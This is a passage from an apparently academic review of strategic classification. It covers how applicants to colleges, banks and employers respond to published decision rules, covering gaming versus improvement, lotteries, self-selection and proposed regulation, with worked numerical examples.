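The paper gives a general test of this kind that makes no assumption about how the earlier decision maker selected people. It measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in acceptance rates between the two groups. The test checks whether any possible set of missing outcomes would place the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, the paper constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. A regulator could use this to show that a better algorithm exists without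 knowing exactly how accurate either algorithm is.

If some possible set of missing outcomes places the current algorithm on the frontier, the test can't show that a better algorithm exists. The paper then describes the range of frontiers consistent with the data. This range is hard to calculate because each possible set of missing outcomes changes the performance of the current algorithm and all its competitors at once. A researcher has to compare the algorithms on the same set, so they can't pair the worst case for one with the best case for another. The paper reduces the task to an optimization problem with a finite number of unknowns.

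It can estimate the frontier itself only under the stronger assumptions that inverse propensity weighting needs. The software and the applications to real data are still in development, so it isn't yet clear how often the weaker assumptions are enough to identify a better algorithm in practice.

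## How applicants respond to a published rule

Lotteries, reject inference and comparisons between judges all take applicants' covariates as given. But once applicants know the rule, their covariates depend on it too, because they can retake a test, pay off a debt or decide not to apply.

### A game in which the college moves first

Vo and colleagues model admissions as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. The college publishes its weights $\theta$. Each applicant then chooses a level of effort $a$, with one entry for each activity, such as test preparation or coursework. A conversion matrix $\mathcal{E}$ gives the effect of each activity on each score:

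$$X = B + \mathcal{E}a$$

The outcome is still $Y = X^\top\theta^* + O$, with $O$ correlated with $B$. The applicant wants a high predicted outcome $X^\top\theta$ but dislikes effort, and the cost of effort grows with its square:

$$u(a) = \gamma\,(B + \mathcal{E}a)^\top\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a\rVert^2$$

The number $\gamma$ measures how much the applicant cares about the prediction. Setting the derivative $\gamma\,\mathcal{E}^\top\theta - a$ to zero gives the best response, $a = \gamma\,\mathcal{E}^\top\theta$.

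The baseline $B$ has dropped out, so a weak applicant and a strong one make the same effort if they share the same $\gamma$ and $\mathcal{E}$. Vo and colleagues assume that all applicants share both. Everyone then adds $\gamma\,\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^\top\theta$ to their scores, and a college with 3,000 places raises its cutoff and admits the same 3,000 people it would have admitted if nobody had responded.

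Differences between applicants change this. Suppose the rule puts a weight of 0.5 on the SAT, $\gamma = 1$, and one applicant can afford a course that makes each hour of preparation twice as productive. This applicant works twice as hard as someone without the course and gains four times as much, 2 units instead of 0.5. If the two started level, the one with the course ends up ahead.

The quadratic model also assumes that applicants always want a higher prediction. Under a hard cutoff, someone who already clears it has no reason to do more. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) derives how applicants respond when acceptance is worth a fixed amount of effort and each covariate takes a fixed amount of effort per unit to raise. Applicants too far below the cutoff stay where they are, and those within reach move exactly to it.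 They change only the covariate that raises their score with the least effort. If acceptance is worth 2 units of effort, SAT and GPA both have a weight of 0.5, and raising SAT by one unit takes 1 unit of effort while raising GPA by one unit takes 2, applicants up to 1 point below the cutoff will raise only their SAT.

### Gaming and improvement

In this literature, gaming is a change that raises only the predicted outcome, and improvement is one that raises the real outcome. The linear model can quantify both. Suppose the two scores are on a common scale, each unit of effort raises one score by one unit ($\mathcal{E}$ is the identity matrix), $\gamma = 1$, and only high-school GPA affects college GPA, with $\theta^* = (0, 0.5)$.

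| Published weights (SAT, GPA) | Effort (SAT, GPA) | Rise in predicted outcome | Rise in real outcome | Cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |

If the college weights both scores, applicants do twice as much work as under the GPA-only rule but end up no better prepared. The college also overestimates how much they have improved. In general, the predicted outcome rises by $\gamma\,\theta^\top\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^\top\theta$, while the actual outcome rises by $\gamma\,\theta^\top\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^\top\theta^*$.

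Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement a rule motivates as the average real outcome after people respond to the rule minus the average before. They say a rule incentivizes improvement if this difference is positive, and gaming otherwise. By this definition, the (0.5, 0.5) rule incentivizes improvement, although half of the rise in predictions comes from gaming.

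A rule can also motivate improvement through a covariate that has no effect on the outcome. Suppose that a unit of effort on coursework raises high-school GPA by 1 and the SAT by 0.5, while test preparation still raises only the SAT. If the college uses the SAT alone, with a weight of 1, applicants put 1 unit of effort into preparation and 0.5 into coursework. Their high-school GPA rises by 0.5, and their college GPA by 0.25. Miller and colleagues give a similar example, in which changing two covariates together takes less effort than changing one alone. To tell whether its rule encourages gaming, a college therefore needs to know both which covariates are causes and what applicants do to change them.

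Applicants respond to how a college combines scores as well as to the weights. Some colleges use an applicant's highest total from a single SAT sitting, while others use a superscore, which adds up the best section scores from different dates. Suppose that each of the two section scores varies by luck with a standard deviation of 30 points, and a student takes the test twice without learning anything in between. On average, the best sitting will be 24 points higher than a single attempt, and the superscore will be 34 points higher.

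*Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (Ling, Sen and Ziani, 2026) adds students' effort to the analysis. In its main model, students facing superscoring prepare less for the first sitting because they keep a good section score once they have it. A student who was lucky in math can then put all further effort into the verbal section. Under some conditions, expected scores rise while total studying falls. The gains go mainly to students who can afford to retake the test. These results come from theory and from simulations calibrated to 2025 College Board data, so they don't measure how much real students cut back on studying.

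### When the response is a covariate shift

Horowitz and Rosenfeld's result implies that a college can keep its old prediction formula if the scores cause the outcome and are independent of the outcome's unobserved causes, because then only the distribution of scores, $P(X)$, changes. In the admissions model, the scores are not independent of those unobserved causes.

To see how large the error can be, take one covariate with a causal effect of $\theta^* = 0.5$, and suppose that background advantages make $E[O \mid B] = 0.5B$. Before anyone responds, $X = B$, so

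$$E[Y \mid X = x] = 0.5x + 0.5x = x$$

Now everyone raises $X$ by 0.4. Someone who reports $x$ has a baseline of $x - 0.4$, so

$$E[Y \mid X = x] = 0.5x + 0.5(x - 0.4) = x - 0.2$$

An applicant who studies harder and raises their score from 1 to 1.4 also raises their expected outcome from 1 to 1.2. The old formula predicts 1.4, which is too high because the applicant's score rose without the advantages that usually go with a higher score.

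Here the error is the same at every score, so the college could correct it by subtracting 0.2. With a hard cutoff, the error depends on the score. Suppose the cutoff is 1, applicants up to 0.4 below it raise their score to exactly 1, and their baselines are evenly spread between 0.6 and 1. Their average baseline is 0.8, so their average outcome is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$. The formula overestimates outcomes for applicants at the cutoff and is right about everyone above it. Nobody now reports a score between 0.6 and 1, so even admitting some rejected applicants by lottery would provide no data on those scores.

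Shrivastava and colleagues assume that the old relation between covariates and outcomes still holds after people change their covariates, so they don't have to sort covariates into causes and non-causes. With a single covariate, they find that the best cutoff is lowest if nobody responds and highest if every response is gaming. If responses improve outcomes as they assume, the best cutoff lies between these two or equals one of them. In the example with hidden advantages, the applicant who moves up by 0.4 would gain 0.4 under their assumption and nothing under pure gaming. The true gain is 0.2, so either assumption could lead the college to the wrong cutoff.

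Horowitz and Rosenfeld used data about card fraud and spam to test the effects of such mistakes, simulating both the responses and how these changed outcomes. They compared an ordinary classifier that ignored responses, one that treated every response as gaming, and their own method, which also estimated how responses change outcomes.

| Method | Accuracy on fraud data | Accuracy on spam data |
|---|---|---|
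| Ignores responses | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Treats every response as gaming | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| Also models changes in outcomes | 86.6% | 92.4% |

In the spam data, the researchers made one covariate helpful in moderation and harmful in excess. The method that assumed people were gaming the rule encouraged them to raise that covariate too far, which turned some good cases into bad ones. Its own estimate of its accuracy was 91.2%, but its real accuracy was 84.0%.

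In the fraud data, the most accurate method left the people it classified worse off on average than the ordinary classifier did. Their average benefit minus the cost of responding was −0.48, compared with 0.25 under the ordinary classifier. Using the method also requires knowing which covariates are causes, although its accuracy fell only slowly as the researchers mislabeled more of them.

### What a decision maker must know to motivate improvement

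Suppose an employer notices that skilled software engineers contribute more to open-source projects. Contributing may build skill, or people who are already skilled may contribute more. Both explanations can fit the same records, but rewarding contributions produces better engineers only if contributing builds skill.

Miller and colleagues proved that this problem is unavoidable. Suppose a procedure takes the joint distribution of the data and the cost of changing each covariate, and returns either a rule that motivates improvement or a correct finding that none exists. This procedure could be applied to two variables with a direct causal link of unknown direction, such as contributions and skill. If people can change only their contributions, a rule that raises skill exists if contributions cause skill, but not if skill causes contributions. The procedure's output would therefore show which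 variable causes the other.

Repeating this for every link in the causal graph gives the direction of every arrow. Observational data generally can't determine these directions, so no procedure can solve every case of the incentive problem from such data alone. The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change in the cause raises the effect on average. The assumption fails if, for instance, raising a covariate helps some people exactly as much as it hurts others.

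The theorem concerns a procedure that works for every causal graph. A particular college might choose a good rule by luck, or already know from other research that coursework matters. It could also run an experiment, and changes in its own published rule can serve as one. Miller and colleagues say that causal knowledge is necessary, but they do not say it is impossible to get. They also point to evidence that intuition is a poor substitute. In one study they cite, rewarding employees for punctuality did not make them more productive, even though the idea sounds plausible.

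### Rules that use only causes

A decision maker that knows the causes could base its rule on them alone. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* that such a rule can be error-free under certain conditions.

Suppose that borrowers with an income of at least 20,000 dollars always repay, and those below 10,000 never do. Those in between repay only if their families can help, which the bank can't observe. If applicants don't change their incomes, the bank will make mistakes about this middle group. But suppose the bank sets a cutoff of 20,000, and a loan is valuable enough that applicants will raise their incomes by up to 10,000 to get one. Everyone in the middle group then reaches 20,000 and repays, with or without family help. The bank rejects the rest, who would have defaulted.

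The rule still makes no errors if applicants are willing to do more. With a limit of 15,000, those who start at 5,000 also reach the cutoff and repay. But if the limit is only 5,000, people with incomes between 10,000 and 15,000 stay where they are, and the bank wrongly refuses those whose families would have helped.

This result can hold even if income is related to family support, because family support no longer matters at incomes above 20,000. But such a safe region must exist, and applicants must be able to reach it. In the linear admissions model, $O$ affects college GPA at every score, so a college can't remove the uncertainty by asking for higher scores.

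Góis and colleagues also studied outcomes that remain uncertain at every income. They considered a bank that trains its model before applicants respond, and measured the model's error by log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The loss after the response has an upper limit if the model uses only causes, but no limit if it also uses covariates that merely correlate with repayment, because applicants can change those covariates until the model is confidently wrong. The upper limit relies on the relation between causes and outcomes staying fixed. In their causal graph, nothing connects the hidden factor to the causal covariates, whereas in the admissions graph, background advantages connect $O$ to $B$.

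Leaving out the other covariates discards information about the hidden factor. In simulations with one causal and one non-causal covariate, when applicants could change their covariates only slightly, the best rule used both. As applicants could change them more, the best rule gave less weight to the non-causal one and eventually dropped it. Rules that used both covariates and were tuned for small responses did badly when applicants responded more strongly than expected.

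A stricter rule can also benefit applicants. It hurts them in the short run, because fewer receive loans and some have to work harder for one, but it can prevent defaults, in which borrowers may lose their homes. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and a bank adopts a stricter rule that anticipates how applicants will respond. The rule leads 20% of applicants to improve and repay instead of gaming and defaulting. It denies loans to another 10%, half of whom would have defaulted and half of whom would have repaid. The extra effort is equivalent to an average loss of 0.05 per applicant. Applicants therefore lose $0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15$ on average, and 25% of them avoid a default. By the condition that Góis and colleagues derive, applicants are better off overall if the harm from a default is greater than $0.15/0.25 = 0.6$, which is less than the value of a loan.

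### Discouraging gaming with a lottery

A decision maker can also weaken the incentive to game a rule by making the reward uncertain. *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents* (Munro, 2020) shows when this is worthwhile. Its motivating example is a promotion on the shopping site Alibaba that offered discounts to customers who had left a product in their cart for 24 hours. Customers began leaving items in their carts, hoping for a lower price.

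In Munro's worked example, half of a store's customers always buy and the other half are reluctant. The store makes a profit of 10 dollars on a sale without a coupon and 5 dollars on a sale with one. Reluctant customers leave the product in their cart and buy only if they get a coupon, and then with 75% probability. Customers who always buy would normally do so at once, but they can wait to look reluctant. The cost of waiting varies across these customers and is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 dollars.

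Suppose the store gives a coupon to a fraction $p$ of the customers who wait. An always-buyer expects to save $5p$ dollars by waiting, so a share $p/2$ of them wait. The average profit per customer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.75 \times 5p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(10 - 5p \times \tfrac{p}{2}\Big) = 5 + 1.875p - 1.25p^2$$

Giving a coupon to everyone who waits earns $5.625, while the best choice, $p = 0.75$, earns $5.703. The difference is small, but it shows that a hard cutoff isn't always best. Even when everyone who waits gets a coupon, each coupon raises profit by an average of 83 cents. A store that looked only at this average would see no reason to hold any back, and would overlook that coupons also attract always-buyers into the waiting group.

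Randomization doesn't help if the people who respond are the ones the decision maker wants. In Munro's second example, a firm offers a product upgrade to customers who complete a certification course. Sophisticated customers benefit from the upgrade, and the offer persuades more of them to take the course. Naive customers never take the course. The firm does best by offering the upgrade to everyone who completes the course and nobody else. Whether randomization helps depends on whether the treatment has a positive or negative effect for the people on the verge of changing their behavior. By the same reasoning, a college that made admission more random would discourage both test preparation and useful coursework.

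The lottery also has to be public and credible. If half of the always-buyers waited regardless of $p$, the store would earn $5 + 0.625p$ and should give everyone who waits a coupon. Munro suggests that an 80% chance of a discount might have improved Alibaba's revenue, but nobody tested this. A lender that already accepts some applicants at random to learn about them could use the same lottery to weaken the incentive to cross the cutoff, since people below it would already have a chance of being accepted.

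### Deciding whether to apply

An applicant's most basic response is to stay away. Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection*, model a firm that uses an algorithm to screen candidates. Those who pass take an accurate but costly test, such as a trial period, and the firm hires those who turn out to be qualified. Applying is free, but the test costs the candidate $c$, measured as a fraction of the value of the job. Candidates don't know whether they will pass the screening or whether they are qualified. They know only their group, such as their current occupation, and a published statistic called precision, the share of people from their group passing the screening who are qualified. A candidate from group $z$ applies if

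$$P(Y = 1 \mid \text{passes screening}, z) \geq c$$

Suppose groups A and B have 100 candidates each, with 60 qualified in A and 30 in B. The algorithm would pass 50 people from A, of whom 40 are qualified, and 30 from B, of whom 18 are qualified, so its precision is 80% for A and 60% for B. If the test costs 0.7, everyone in A applies and nobody in B does. The firm will then have no data on group B, even though it rejected nobody from that group.

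Stricter screening can lead group B to apply again. If the algorithm passed only 15 people from B, of whom 12 were qualified, the precision would rise to 80% and everyone in B would apply. Candidates lose nothing if they fail the screening, but they lose 0.7 if they pass it and then fail the test. They therefore prefer an algorithm that would screen them out if they were likely to fail the test.

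The firm can use this to choose who applies. When both groups apply, the screening algorithm correctly classifies 70 of the 100 people in A and 79 of the 100 in B, for an accuracy of 74.5%. Suppose the firm instead lets everyone from A through the screening. Precision in A falls to 60% and nobody from A applies, so the firm raises the algorithm's accuracy among actual applicants to 79% by driving away 60 qualified people. Horowitz and colleagues prove that if every group's share of qualified candidates is below $c$, and the model can adjust its scores separately for each group, the rule with the highest accuracy among applicants attracts only one group.

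A real employer might not do this, because it wants good employees more than it wants an accurate algorithm. In the example, it would lose 40 hires from group A by using the trick. The result is more worrying if the firm automatically retrains its algorithm for accuracy on whoever applies, because the exclusion could then happen without anyone intending it.

Horowitz and colleagues tested several training methods on two public datasets, Adult and Bank, with simulated decisions to apply. They grouped people by race in Adult and by job in Bank. The table gives averages over ten random splits of the data, with a test cost of 0.7.

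| Training method | Adult: accuracy among applicants | Adult: groups applying (of 4) | Bank: accuracy among applicants | Bank: groups applying (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores self-selection | 85.2% | 3.0 | 80.9% | 5.4 |
| Adjusts only the cutoff | 87.4% | 2.1 | 90.0% | 1.5 |
| Anticipates self-selection | 91.1% | 1.1 | 90.1% | 1.8 |
| Anticipates it without using group membership | 86.0% | 2.5 | 87.9% | 6.7 |
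| Anticipates it with similar pass rates across groups | 86.5% | 0.6 | 87.3% | 0.9 |

The method that anticipated self-selection was the most accurate, but it usually attracted only one or two groups. The ordinary method, which ignored self-selection, could also deter applicants, and at a test cost of 0.8 it attracted nobody in any of the ten splits of the Bank data.

Requiring equal pass rates was meant to limit the firm's power over who applies. Horowitz and colleagues argue that groups would then apply in order of their share of qualified candidates, whatever algorithm the firm used. But this holds only if qualified people also pass at the same rate in every group. With equal pass rates alone, the algorithm could pass 30 people from each group, of whom 18 were qualified in A and 24 in B. Only B would then apply, although A has twice as many qualified candidates. In the experiments, the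 similar-pass-rate method attracted less than one group on average, so in some splits nobody applied.

A more direct remedy is to subsidize the test. In the original example, precision for group B was 60%, so reducing the cost of the test for its members from 0.7 to 0.6 would be enough to make them apply.

Changes in who takes part can also make a decision maker misread its own results. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) studies people who decide whether to pay for a trial that might prove their product effective. Making the trial easier to pass gives each product a better chance, but it can still raise the failure rate among effective products in the trial by attracting ones that are only slightly effective. Suppose 100 effective products enter under a strict standard and 20 fail. Under a looser standard, only 15 of those 100 would fail, but 100 slightly effective products also enter,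 and 50 of them fail. The failure rate rises from 20% to 32.5%. Whether it rises in practice depends on how many products are only slightly effective.

In the screening model, the decision to apply depends only on a person's group, which the firm records. Self-selection therefore changes $P(X)$ but not $P(Y \mid X)$. If people also know things about themselves that the firm doesn't, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes as well, as it did among the bank's borrowers when the loan officer knew about applicants' jobs. The bank had files on the people it rejected, but a firm usually has no record of people who never applied, so it can't weight its data to represent them and may not know how many there are.

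## Choosing the best applicants and motivating them to improve

A college that knows how applicants will respond to its weights can choose them accordingly, but it also has to decide whose outcomes to raise. If it cares about all applicants, it should publish the weights that prompt the most useful studying. If it cares only about the students it admits, it can also raise their average grades by admitting different people. The weights that pick the strongest students may differ from those that prompt the most useful studying. In their 2024 paper on admissions, Vo and colleagues derive the best rule for a college that cares only about the students it admits, and argue that a regulator may need to restrain such a college.

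### Base performance and improvement

In the admissions model, $Y = X^\top\theta^* + O$ and $X = B + \mathcal{E}a$, so the average outcome among admitted students splits into two parts:

$$E[Y \mid W = 1; \theta] = E[B^\top\theta^* + O \mid W = 1; \theta] + E[(\mathcal{E}a)^\top\theta^* \mid W = 1; \theta]$$

The first part is base performance, the average GPA the admitted students would have earned without responding to the rule. The second is improvement, the amount their response adds to it.

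If the college averaged over all applicants instead, base performance would be $E[B^\top\theta^* + O]$. The published weights would not affect it, because they change neither applicants' baselines nor the unobserved influences on their grades. Only improvement would depend on the rule. When the college averages only over the applicants it admits, base performance also depends on the rule, because the rule determines who gets in.

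### The best rule for one college

Vo and colleagues make three assumptions to find the best weights. First, all applicants have the same $\gamma$ and $\mathcal{E}$, so each improves by $\gamma\,\theta^\top\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^\top\theta^*$. Second, base performance is a linear function of the weights, $\alpha^\top\theta + \beta$, where each entry of $\alpha$ is the gain in base performance per unit of weight added to one score. Third, the vector of weights has length at most 1. Without this limit, the college could keep raising outcomes by scaling up all its weights, because applicants in the model work harder when effort raises their predicted outcome by more.

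The college then maximizes $(\alpha + \gamma\,\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^\top\theta^*)^\top\theta + \beta$. For a vector of limited length, this is largest when $\theta$ points in the same direction as the term in parentheses:

$$\theta^{\mathrm{AO}} = \frac{\alpha + \gamma\,\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^\top\theta^*}{\lVert \alpha + \gamma\,\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^\top\theta^* \rVert}$$

In the earlier example, each unit of effort raises one score by one unit, $\gamma = 1$, and only high-school GPA affects college GPA, with $\theta^* = (0, 0.5)$. Suppose also that $\alpha = (0.5, 0)$, so a college that weights the SAT admits stronger students. This can happen even though the SAT has no effect on college grades, because high scorers tend to have other advantages. The table leaves out the constant $\beta$.

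| Published weights (SAT, GPA) | Base performance | Improvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

The best rule is a compromise that picks students less well than the SAT-only rule and motivates them less than the GPA-only rule. The college would not face this tradeoff if $\alpha$ pointed in the same direction as $\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^\top\theta^*$.

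The best rule can even make applicants perform worse. Suppose high grades come mostly from schools that grade generously and prepare students badly, so that $\alpha = (0, -1)$. The sum is then $(0, -1) + (0, 0.5) = (0, -0.5)$, and the best rule is $(0, -1)$, which penalizes good grades. The college gains 1 in base performance, but applicants let their grades slip and lose 0.5 in college GPA.

This last result depends on the linearity assumption, which fails if a college fills a fixed number of places from the top of a ranking. Multiplying all the weights by 0.01 changes neither the ranking nor base performance, but it reduces $\alpha^\top\theta$ to a hundredth of its value. A college that ranked applicants could therefore publish $(0, -0.01)$, admit the same students as under $(0, -1)$, and lose only 0.005 from their response. This probably wouldn't work in practice, since applicants care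 about getting in, not about the size of a predicted GPA. Still, the length of $\theta$ matters in the model in a way that it wouldn't for a real ranking. The limit on length also depends on units, so measuring the SAT in hundreds of points would change the best rule. The conflict between picking and motivating doesn't depend on these details, because it concerns the relative weights of the two scores.

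### Who has a reason to improve

A pass-fail cutoff motivates only the applicants just below it. *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (Augias and Perez-Richet, 2023) studies an institution that wants to select people with the highest values of one characteristic, which people can genuinely improve at a cost. The institution could also motivate people who already clear the cutoff by making acceptance more likely at higher values, but it would then reject some people who had invested and discourage people lower down who would have worked to reach the cutoff. If the cost of improving rises with the square of the improvement, and higher values of the characteristic are rarer, these losses always outweigh the gain, so a pass-fail cutoff is the best rule, including when places are limited.

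*Strategic Ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) reaches a different conclusion for a school that admits by rank. When some applicants are exceptionally skilled, the school can sometimes raise the average score of its own students by offering three different chances of admission, because the top applicants then compete for the highest one. In this model effort multiplies skill, so extra work by the most skilled applicants adds the most. Augias and Perez-Richet instead assume that investment adds to the characteristic, and that acceptance depends on its level, not on rank. Whether a cutoff is best therefore depends on how effort improves applicants in a given setting.

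The school's interest can also differ from society's. Suppose a school has places for 20% of applicants, using the functions behind Liu and colleagues' figures. If it admits the top 20%, its students have an average score of 1.6. Everyone else gives up and scores zero, so the average across all applicants is 0.32. If the school instead gives each of the top 43% a 47% chance of admission, the average among its students falls to 0.94, but the average across all applicants rises to 0.40 because more of them have a reason to work.

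### Incorrect predictions and lost places

In the example with $\alpha = (0.5, 0)$, the college scores applicants with the weights (0.71, 0.71), although the causal parameters are (0, 0.5). Vo and colleagues say that such a rule relies on incorrect predictions and unjustly reduces some applicants' chances, compared with a rule that uses the causal parameters. If baseline scores are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and the college admits 3,000 of 10,000 applicants, about 1,100 applicants it would have admitted on GPA alone lose their places to others with higher SAT scores.

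It is less clear that this loss is unjust. A prediction based on $X^\top\theta^*$ ignores any information in the scores about $O$. If high SAT scores go with family support that also improves grades, an applicant with a low score really is likely to earn lower grades. Someone might still object that it is unfair to admit students partly for their family circumstances, but that objection applies even when the prediction is accurate.

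Vo and colleagues also derive a limit on how many applicants lose a substantial chance of admission. Write $\xi(\theta)$ for an applicant's chance under the weights $\theta$. Then, for any loss $M > 0$,

$$\Pr\big[\xi(\theta^*) - \xi(\theta^{\mathrm{AO}}) > M\big] \leq \Phi\left(\frac{-M/L - \lambda}{\sigma\,\lVert\theta^{\mathrm{AO}} - \theta^*\rVert}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each baseline score, and $L$ is the most that the chance of admission can rise per unit of predicted outcome. The term $\lambda$ is the extra amount that applicants' responses add to their predicted outcomes under the college's preferred rule. If $\theta^{\mathrm{AO}} = (0, 1)$, $\theta^* = (0, 0.5)$, $\sigma = 1$ and $L = 0.25$, then $\lambda = 1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, and at most about 1% of applicants lose more than 10 percentage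 points.

This result is less reassuring than it looks because it requires $\alpha$ to lie along the same line as $\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^\top\theta^*$, so it doesn't cover the (0.71, 0.71) rule or the 1,100 people who lost places under it. It also assumes that a given predicted outcome always brings the same chance of admission. Under that assumption, a rule that raises everyone's prediction improves everyone's chances, but a college with 3,000 places can't improve everyone's chances.

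### The case for a regulator

The regulation that Vo and colleagues propose would require

$$\cos(\theta, \mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^\top\theta^*) > 0$$

Since improvement is $\gamma\,\theta^\top\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^\top\theta^*$, the condition requires applicants' responses to raise their real outcomes. It would forbid the rule that penalizes good grades. It would allow the (0.71, 0.71) rule and the (0.995, 0.1) rule, which puts almost all its weight on the SAT and improves college GPA by only 0.05.

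One argument for regulation is that a college's gains from better selection come partly at the expense of other colleges. When it admits a stronger student, that student usually doesn't go to another college, whereas an applicant who learns more is better prepared wherever they go. In the example, moving from the GPA-only rule to the (0.71, 0.71) rule gains the college 0.21 grade points per student, or about 620 across its 3,000 students. But each of the 10,000 applicants improves by 0.15 less, a total loss of about 1,460 if high-school GPA matters as much wherever the rejected applicants go. The proposed condition would allow this change, so a regulator who cares about the total would need a stricter one. The argument is weaker if students do much better at some colleges than at others, because selection can then create value by matching students to colleges that suit them.

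To apply even the weak condition, the regulator must know how each score affects college GPA and how applicants' efforts change their scores. The available records come from selected students, and background advantages confound them. Suppose the regulator used ordinary regression and estimated the direction of improvement as (0.4, 0.4), when it is really (0, 0.5). It would approve the weights (0.96, −0.29), which lower applicants' college GPA by 0.14.

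### When applicants respond differently

The regulator's task becomes harder if effort has different effects for different people. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the assumption of identical applicants as often unrealistic and gives school admissions as an example.

Suppose that for a fifth of applicants, a unit of test preparation raises the SAT by 1 but takes so much time from schoolwork that it lowers high-school GPA by 0.5. A unit of coursework raises their GPA by only 0.25. Under the (0.71, 0.71) rule, their college GPA falls by 0.07, while everyone else's rises by 0.35. College GPA still rises on average, so a regulator that checked only the average would approve the rule. These applicants would also lose places, because their predicted outcomes rise by only 0.16, compared with 1 for everyone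 else.

A decision maker that wants everyone to improve can still make one group worse off. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) considers a decision maker that rejects nobody and chooses its rule to maximize the combined improvement of two groups. The groups have different costs of changing their covariates, and each sees only part of the rule because its members learn about it from their peers. In one example, the first group's outcome rises by 2.11 and the second's falls by 0.16. Only the second of two covariates affects the outcome, but the best rule puts a negative weight on the first. The second group sees only that negative weight, so its members lower their first covariate, which also lowers their second. The paper proves that neither group gets worse if one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, so differences in information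 alone can't cause this harm.

They also show that, if everyone knows the full rule, publishing the true causal weights harms no group. In the admissions model, if $\theta$ is a positive multiple of $\theta^*$, a person with conversion matrix $\mathcal{E}_i$ improves by a positive multiple of $\lVert\mathcal{E}_i^\top\theta^*\rVert^2$, which can't be negative. A regulator could therefore require causal weights without knowing how each applicant responds, though it would still have to know $\theta^*$. In the example with $\alpha = (0.5, 0)$, this requirement would reduce the college's result from 0.71 to 0.5.

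A college could instead change what it tells applicants. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) shows that recommending specific actions can ensure that people's responses don't harm them, even if the decision maker doesn't know how each person reacts. This guarantee covers applicants' welfare, not their later grades.

Differences in how applicants respond also complicate the college's own choice. People who respond strongly are more likely to get in, so improvement among admitted students no longer equals improvement among applicants. *Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (Sahoo and Wager, 2022) allows for such differences among people competing for limited places. It shows that with many applicants, the score needed for acceptance settles near an equilibrium value, and it gives a way to estimate how a small change in the rule would affect the decision maker's results. A college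 could use these estimates to adjust its weights step by step, but it would still be pursuing its own objective, so the case for regulation would remain.

### Several colleges

Applicants usually prepare for more than one college. If they give college $j$ a weight of $\gamma_j$, their best response is $a = \mathcal{E}^\top\sum_j \gamma_j\theta_j$, and the average outcome among students who enroll at college $i$ is

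$$E[B^\top\theta_i^* + O_i \mid Z = i] + \Big(\sum_j \gamma_j\theta_j\Big)^\top\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^\top\theta_i^*$$

where $Z$ is the college that the student attends. The improvement term is a sum with a separate contribution from each college's rule. Vo and colleagues assume that base performance has the same form, with one part that depends only on the college's own weights and another that depends only on its rivals' weights. The rivals' choices then raise or lower the college's result without changing which weights are best for it. It has a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the others do. With the earlier assumptions about linearity and length, this is

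$$\theta_i^{\mathrm{AO}} = \frac{\alpha_i + \gamma_i\,\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^\top\theta_i^*}{\lVert\alpha_i + \gamma_i\,\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^\top\theta_i^*\rVert}$$

Colleges that compete for the same students often violate the assumption about base performance. Suppose two colleges have 100 places each. One hundred applicants have outstanding SAT scores and would earn an average college GPA of 3.4, another 100 have outstanding school grades and would average 3.3, and the rest would average 3.0. If both colleges pursue the same group, each enrolls half of it and fills its other 50 places with applicants from the 3.0 group.

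| Rival pursues | College's average if it pursues high SAT scores | College's average if it pursues high school grades |
|---|---|---|
| High SAT scores | 3.20 | 3.30 |
| High school grades | 3.40 | 3.15 |

The college does best by choosing the group its rival ignores, so it has no dominant strategy. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds a similar effect among employers. In equilibrium, a firm may interview candidates from the top and third tenths but skip the second to avoid competition.

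Even when a dominant strategy exists, it can leave every college worse off. Suppose that two colleges both have $\alpha = (0.5, 0)$ and $\theta^* = (0, 0.5)$, that applicants care about them equally, with $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 0.5$, and that neither college's rule affects the other's base performance. Each college's best weights are then (0.89, 0.45), and each gets 0.67. If both used (0.71, 0.71), each would get 0.71. Neither will do so on its own, because a college that shifts weight from the SAT to GPA bears the full loss in base performance but shares the resulting improvement with its rival. The colleges themselves therefore have a reason to want regulation, but the proposed condition wouldn't help, since both pairs of weights satisfy it.

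The condition also protects applicants less when there are several colleges. It ensures that a college's own rule pushes its students toward improvement, but they may respond more strongly to a more popular college whose rule pushes them away from it. The bound on lost admission chances also needs a further condition, which holds if the colleges applicants care about have sufficiently similar causal parameters.

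### Gains in the simulations

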